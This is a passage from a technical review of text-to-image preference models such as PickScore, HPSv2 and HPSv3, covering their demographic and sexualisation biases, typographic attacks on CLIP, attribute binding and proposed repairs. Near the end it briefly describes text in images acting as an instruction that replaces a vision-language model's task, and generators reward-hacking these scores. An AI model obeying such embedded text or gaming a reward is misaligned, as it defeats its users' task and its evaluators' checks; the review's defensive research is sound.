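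*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the preference datasets Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 both strongly favour images of White people, and concludes that PickScore and both versions of HPSv2 amplify this bias. The two studies' results agree for HPSv2, so preference data most likely strengthened a lean that CLIP already had. Their results conflict for PickScore, where the audit suggests that fine-tuning weakened the lean towards White people, though perhaps only for the prompts and generators it used. Cai and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that the data matter. They trained reward models on data with a deliberately different mix of people and found that this could steer which people appeared in generated videos.

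CLIP and the preference models both show occupational stereotypes. In the audit, the models tended to score women higher than men for jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and men higher for jobs that mostly men do. The published analysis doesn't make clear whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened this bias.

### Sexualised images and the Pick-a-Pic prompts

Of the rewards the audit tested, including CLIP and HPSv2, PickScore caused the largest overall increase in sexualised content. The prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women in ordinary situations, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. A classifier sorted the images into neutral ones and three levels of content unsuitable for a workplace. Optimising PickScore raised the share of non-neutral images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as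 much for women as for men.

This indicates that preference training added the bias, or at least made it much stronger than in the backbone. The comparison with CLIP is weaker because CLIP's score had a lower weight, but HPSv2 probably applied about as much optimization pressure as PickScore and had a smaller effect. Again, two models with the same backbone behaved differently after training on different preference data.

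The prompts in Pick-a-Pic are a likely reason for PickScore's bias toward nudity. If some of the dataset's anonymous users were looking for sexual images, their choices taught the model to reward nudity. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, so its filtering was inadequate. HPDv2 instead used paid annotators and prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten.

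Users' choices under sexual prompts can affect how a preference model scores images for non-sexual prompts. Training can reduce the loss by raising the image-only part of the score for images that show bare skin. That part is the same for every prompt, so these images also score higher for "a woman reading a book". Ordinary prompts may add to this bias if users tended to choose the more revealing of two images.

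The audit didn't test this explanation, and its ImageReward result is a reason for some caution. ImageReward's annotators rated harmlessness, yet optimising for its score still sexualised women more than men with one of the three generators. The generators' own training images may therefore contribute to the difference between women and men. Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts and repeating the audit would show how much of the effect comes from those prompts. PickScore's training run is short, so sorting the prompts would probably take more effort than retraining the model.

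## Whether another backbone or added checks remove the weaknesses

Better preference data could remove biases that the data introduced, but CLIP's own weaknesses would remain. Developers can address those by replacing the backbone, repairing CLIP, or training on pairs chosen to expose them.

### HPSv3 and its scoring head

*HPSv3* replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. (Su and colleagues name the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its base, but the HPSv3 paper names Qwen2-VL.) The image and the prompt enter the same network, so the model, unlike CLIP with its two separate encoders, can compare single words with parts of the picture before it produces a score.

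A small network on top, the scoring head, turns the result into two numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. HPSv3 treats the score as a normal distribution with these values and averages the predicted preference over both images' distributions:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} \, \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1) \, \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2) \, dr_1 \, dr_2$$

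If annotators disagree about a kind of image, training can increase the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores instead of forcing the two images' mean scores apart. This loss raised accuracy over the ordinary loss by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic's test set and 0.6 points on HPSv3's own test set.

The 1.5 million comparisons used to train HPSv3 come from parts of the older datasets, Midjourney users' choices, and HPDv3, a new dataset that includes high-quality photographs and images from recent generators. HPSv3 predicts 76.9% of the choices in HPDv3's test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 65.3% for HPSv2. On the test sets of Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward, it leads the better of those two models by only 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

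### New backbone or new data?

HPSv3 also reports results for CLIP-H trained on the new data mix and Qwen2-VL-7B trained on the older datasets. Together with PickScore and HPSv2, these runs cover most combinations of backbone and data. The table gives accuracy on HPDv3's test set.

| Training data | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 65.6% (PickScore) | 64.9% |
| HPDv2 | 65.3% (HPSv2) | 66.6% |
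| HPSv3's mix | 63.5% | 76.9% (HPSv3) |

The larger backbone and the new data each help little alone, but together they produce a gain of more than ten points. With the old data, the larger backbone changes results by about a point in either direction. It also does no better on the old datasets' own test sets, scoring 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic (PickScore gets 70.5%) and 82.3% on HPDv2 (HPSv2 gets 83.3%).

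The CLIP result on the new mix looks too low, though. That model predicted 63.9% of Pick-a-Pic's test choices, although its training data included 350,000 Pick-a-Pic comparisons, while PickScore reached 70.5% with the same architecture. Every backbone used the same training settings, which may have suited CLIP badly. A better-tuned CLIP might close part of the gap.

A vision-language model isn't always better than CLIP. The two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% on HPDv3 after the same training, and did worse than CLIP on the other three test sets.

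### Example images from DanceGRPO

The HPSv3 paper compared the scores as rewards by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Separate runs used ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3. The generator trained on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories, decorative lights and objects that weren't in the prompt. The one trained on HPSv3 produced more natural colours and fewer distortions.

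This comparison consists only of example images, with no fault counts or human ratings, and 300 iterations may not raise every reward by a comparable amount. Other evidence is less favourable to vision-language rewards. Training on HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's results on long prompts in Ban's experiments, and UnifiedReward, which also uses a vision-language model, pushed FLUX.1-dev towards dark pictures.

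*HPSv3++* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for images of the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82 as a generator was trained. It interprets this as HPSv3 becoming unable to tell good images from bad. But the images were also becoming more alike, so accurate scores should have become less spread out too.

### Swapped attributes under HPSv3

Su and colleagues tested several preference models by giving each an image with a right and a wrong description, so random guessing would score 50%.

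| Model | Winoground | Swapped words (SugarCrepe) | Positions (What'sUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 83.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 89.4% |

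HPSv3 judges object positions far better than the CLIP-based models, but it only matches plain CLIP on swapped words. An untuned vision-language model gets nearly all of the swapped-word tests right. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training destroyed much of the ability that made the backbone attractive.

The size of that loss is uncertain because Qwen2.5-VL-7B isn't HPSv3's actual backbone. The paper's own experiment with Qwen3-2B used the right baseline and also found a large loss, so the effect is probably real. Part of the loss may come from $b$, the text-only part of the score, which doesn't cancel in this test. HPSv3 may therefore be better at comparing two images for one prompt than the table suggests.

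The annotators' instructions are another possible cause. Annotators were told to make a judgment that combined detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and were warned not to consider only how well the image matched the text.

The table may also show how fine-tuning affected PickScore and HPSv2. Su's CLIP has an accuracy of 57.1% on ImageReward's data, the same as the HPSv3 paper gives for ViT-H/14, so it may well be the model that PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from. If it is, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on swapped words by seven points in PickScore and five in HPSv2. The drifting $b$ could account for some of this drop too.

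Su's team looked for ways to keep the backbone's abilities. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models didn't help. Training without a scoring head worked better. The team asked the model whether the picture was a good image of the prompt, and fine-tuned the probability of the answer "Yes" on the preference pairs. This is close to VQAScore with preference training added. Visual ability declined only mildly, but accuracy at predicting preferences was about two points lower than with a scoring head.

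### Misleading words and larger language models

Nobody seems to have tested HPSv3 on pictures that contain misleading words. The closest evidence comes from Westerhoff and colleagues, who also tested vision-language models on the SCAM photographs, asking each model to choose between the object and the word on the sticky note.

All the LLaVA models tested use the same image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with a slightly larger input image. On its own, this encoder correctly identifies an object with a handwritten word beside it 33.9% of the time.

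| Model | Clean | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| The CLIP encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |

The 34B result shows that the encoder passes on enough information about the object for a language model to identify it despite the written word. The smaller models mostly fail to use that information. Size may not be the only reason, since the 34B and 13B versions use language models from different families, Yi and Vicuna. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%. GPT-4o did best with 96.8%.

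HPSv3 is about the same size as the weaker LLaVA models, which score 58% in SCAM, compared with 63% for the CLIP-H model behind PickScore. Replacing CLIP with a language model of this size could therefore make the weakness worse. But SCAM includes no Qwen models, and preference training could raise or lower the score.

Two simple remedies failed. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question left the error rates almost unchanged. The second was to train a 7B LLaVA with an image encoder that gets 74.8% of the handwritten cases right on its own. This model got 45.5% right, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA. It was also worse on clean photographs, so the new encoder may simply have needed different training settings.

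Researchers were still developing defences for these models in August 2026, when *QuISE* (2026) proposed one that edits misleading content in the image. Its review of earlier attacks describes how text in an image can act as an instruction and replace the task the model was given, a risk that CLIP doesn't have. A generator trained against a vision-language judge could in principle learn to produce such text.

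Another option is a backbone that never learned from captions. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) builds a reward on DINO, a model trained on images alone, and reports better images and more accurate lettering than the original generator produced. Training without captions avoids parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in an image. But DINO also has no text encoder, so it can't check by itself whether an image matches its prompt, such as whether a red object should have been blue.

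### Switching off the heads that read

*Dyslexify* repairs CLIP without further training. In CLIP's image encoder, attention heads collect information from the patches into a summary vector, layer by layer, and this vector becomes the image's final vector. To find out when the summary vector contains the written word, *Dyslexify* trained simple classifiers on it after each layer. Their accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the end, while information about the object built up gradually.

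*Dyslexify*'s score for a head's attention to writing is a sum over images:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ in image $x$. The method then takes the heads in order from the highest score down, sets each one's contribution to the summary vector to zero, and keeps the head off if accuracy on images with misleading words improves. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row haven't helped. In another experiment, strengthening the attention these heads paid to the patches made misleading words more effective, and weakening it made them less effective, so the heads cause the errors rather than just being active when they occur.

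PickScore and HPSv2 use the ViT-H/14 architecture. In a model with this architecture, switching off 24 attention heads raised accuracy from 53.1% to 68.3% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading labels, and from 54.1% to 75.3% on ImageNet-100 images with typed words. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell by only 0.34 points. Finding the heads took less than seven hours on one GPU, and the modified model runs as fast as the original.

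The main drawback is that the model gets worse at reading. Its accuracy at choosing which word from a short list appeared in a picture fell from 63.5% to 51.3%. A cruder defence, which detects text with a separate program and blurs it, protected better. It brought accuracy on images with typed words to 80.0% with no loss on ordinary images, but the detector has to process every picture.

Dyslexify should fit PickScore and HPSv2 well, since both score an image by its summary vector alone. It fits MPS and HPSv3 less well because their scores also draw on the vectors of individual patches, which still encode the writing in the image.

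### A learned word in the prompt

An earlier repair changes the text instead of the image encoder. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained a single new word vector and placed it before the name of an object, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Both encoders stayed frozen. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + 3 \, L_{\text{identity}}$$

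The first part rewards correct classification of images with a wrong label written on them. The second penalises any change in how CLIP classifies the unaltered images, so that "[DP] dog" still means "dog".

With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5% on real photographs with misleading labels and from 34.6% to 44.2% on images with typed misleading labels, but fell by 0.6 points on ordinary images. In *Dyslexify*'s comparison on ViT-L/14, switching off heads worked better on two sets of photographs, while the prefix worked better on a third by 22 points, so neither method is clearly better.

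The same prefix also improved an object detector built on CLIP, without new training, so it may help other models derived from CLIP. But preference training changes the text encoder, so PickScore would probably need its own prefix. Prompts also rarely consist of a single object name, so someone would have to decide which nouns get the prefix in a prompt like "a dog chasing a cat past a bakery".

### When the prompt asks for lettering

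No published work seems to have applied Dyslexify or Defense-Prefix to a preference model. Both were tested on classification, where text in the image is always a distraction, but in image generation the prompt often asks for it.

For the prompt "a bakery with a sign that says FRESH BREAD", a preference model should score an image with the correctly spelled sign above one that says "FRESH BRAED". With its reading heads switched off, the model has less information for telling the two apart, so it may score the prettier bakery higher. As a reward, it would do less to discourage bad spelling. Blurring all the text would make this worse, because the two signs would look almost identical.

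Switching off the heads could also hurt performance on prompts that don't ask for text. In the smallest CLIP that *Dyslexify* examined, the head with the highest score also responded to watermarks and copyright notices. If PickScore has learned from people's choices to penalise stray writing, it may rely on the same heads to detect it.

One solution would be to use the repaired model only for prompts that don't request text, and the original model plus a text-recognition reward for the rest. Defense-Prefix might allow a finer distinction within a single prompt, with the prefix placed before "bakery" but not before "FRESH BREAD", so that only the bakery has to appear as an object. Whether one vector can do this in a long prompt would need testing.

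### Matching words to patches

The newest repair for binding is also small. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps OpenAI's ViT-L/14 frozen and adds a module with about 520,000 trainable parameters that matches the words of two captions to image patches. The module limits both the weight each word can distribute and the weight each patch can receive. Ordinary attention doesn't limit what a patch receives, so every word can put all its weight on the same patch. The module's output corrects the difference between CLIP's scores for the two captions.

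| Test | CLIP | BindCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (the cat-and-door tests) | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Relations, such as who eats what | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Both arrangements of a pair right (What'sUp) | 1.0% | 4.1% |

These gains are modest. The 95% confidence interval for swapped attributes runs from −0.5 to +6.6 points, so the true gain could be zero. Koishigarina's single matrix raised accuracy on the cat-and-door tests by about six points, compared with 1.8 here, but the two papers started from different CLIP models.

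Matching words to patches doesn't seem to help with attributes. When Song's team kept the total weight of each word and patch but ignored which belonged together, accuracy on relations fell by 0.97 points, as expected, but accuracy on attributes rose by 0.88.

BindCLIP hasn't been applied to a preference model, and it would need changes first because it compares two captions for one image, while PickScore compares two images for one prompt. The cross-attention module in MPS already does something similar for two images and one prompt, and it raised accuracy in judging fit to the prompt by about two points.

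### Pairs that differ only in the weakness

These repairs leave the preference data as they are. Targeted pairs could instead make the weakness costly during training. Suppose image A shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and image B is a copy with the colours exchanged. Use the pair twice, once with the prompt that fits A and once with the prompt that fits B. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two images' general appeal, $a_A - a_B$, and let $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ be the advantage in fit that the correct image has under each prompt. The combined loss is

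$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma+\delta)}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma'-\delta)}\right)$$

A model that ignores the arrangement has $\gamma = \gamma' = 0$. Its loss is then lowest at $\delta = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, the same as guessing. Any bonus for the prettier image lowers the loss under one prompt and raises it at least as much under the other. The loss can fall below 1.39 only if the score responds to which object is red.

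The same design works for lettering. One image shows a dog in a park beside a blank sign, and the other shows an empty park with "DOG" written on the sign. The first image should score higher for the prompt "a dog in a park", and the second should score higher for "a park with a sign that says DOG". Without the second prompt, the model could learn to penalise all writing.

The editing has to be equally visible in both images. If the wrong image is always the edited one, a model can learn to recognise editing, much as Ba's model got a perfect score by telling two generators apart.

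Azuma and Matsui's comparison includes PAINT, an older method that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on images with misleading words and then averages the new weights with the original ones, giving the new ones 35%. PAINT raised accuracy by 15 points on typed words, which resembled the training images, but by only eight on real photographs. This suggests that training pairs would need many kinds of lettering.

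No preference model in the literature covered here has been trained on image pairs with misleading words or deliberately swapped attributes. The CrossPairs that Su and colleagues made from existing datasets of questions about images come closest to pairs with swapped attributes, but they vary the description instead of the image. A preference model trained partly on CrossPairs predicted preferences at least as well as existing models and was much better at choosing the right description.

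Using it to choose the best of several generated images also improved GenEval results by an average of 4.0%, and using it for reinforcement learning improved them by 5.5%. It outperformed HPSv3, which had six times as many preference pairs. GenEval matters more here than the tests with descriptions, because those tests have the same format as the training pairs.

*HPSv3++* has people judge an image's beauty separately from its fit to the prompt, which covers objects, attributes, positions and the rendering of text. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, Qwen-Image, so a model can't pick the better one by recognising the newer generator. HPSv3++ is 86.7% accurate on HPDv3, almost ten points above HPSv3, and training with it improved several generators' GenEval scores.

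Its 88.1% accuracy on the fit labels is less impressive than it looks because the team discarded a label if both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with the annotators. This cut the fit labels by about a third, from 145,000 to 95,000. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes, but the filter also removes cases in which people noticed an error that both models missed. A model would most need those examples to overcome a shared weakness.

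### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it improves | Cost or limit | Test on a preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language backbone (*HPSv3*) | Preference accuracy and positions, but not swapped words compared with CLIP | A much larger model, trained on 48 GPUs | Yes, though not with misleading words |
| *Dyslexify* | Misleading words, by 15 to 27 points on photographs | Worse reading | None |
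| Defense-Prefix | Misleading words, by about 18 points on photographs | Unclear placement in long prompts | None |
| BindCLIP | Relations by about three points, attributes by about two | Compares captions, not images | None |
| CrossPairs | Binding, positions and counting | Natural wrong descriptions needed | Yes, with vision-language backbones |
| Separate labels for fit (*HPSv3++*) | Preference accuracy and GenEval | New annotations, filtered by models | Yes, with a vision-language backbone |

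CrossPairs have the best evidence for fixing binding, since they improve both the preference model and the generated images. For misleading words in images, Dyslexify is the easiest repair to try on PickScore. A researcher could switch off the attention heads that respond to written text, repeat the label test, and check how much of the 70.5% accuracy on Pick-a-Pic remains.

Checks can also be added while a generator trains, without changing the preference model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a veto on garbled text, and Hong and colleagues reduced visual distortions with ArtifactReward. Each check covers only the fault it was built to find. Wang and colleagues added CLIP's score to HPSv2 as a more general corrective, which reduced reward hacking but didn't end it. CLIP would be a poor choice for catching prompt words that appear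 as unrequested text in the image, because its score rises when they do.
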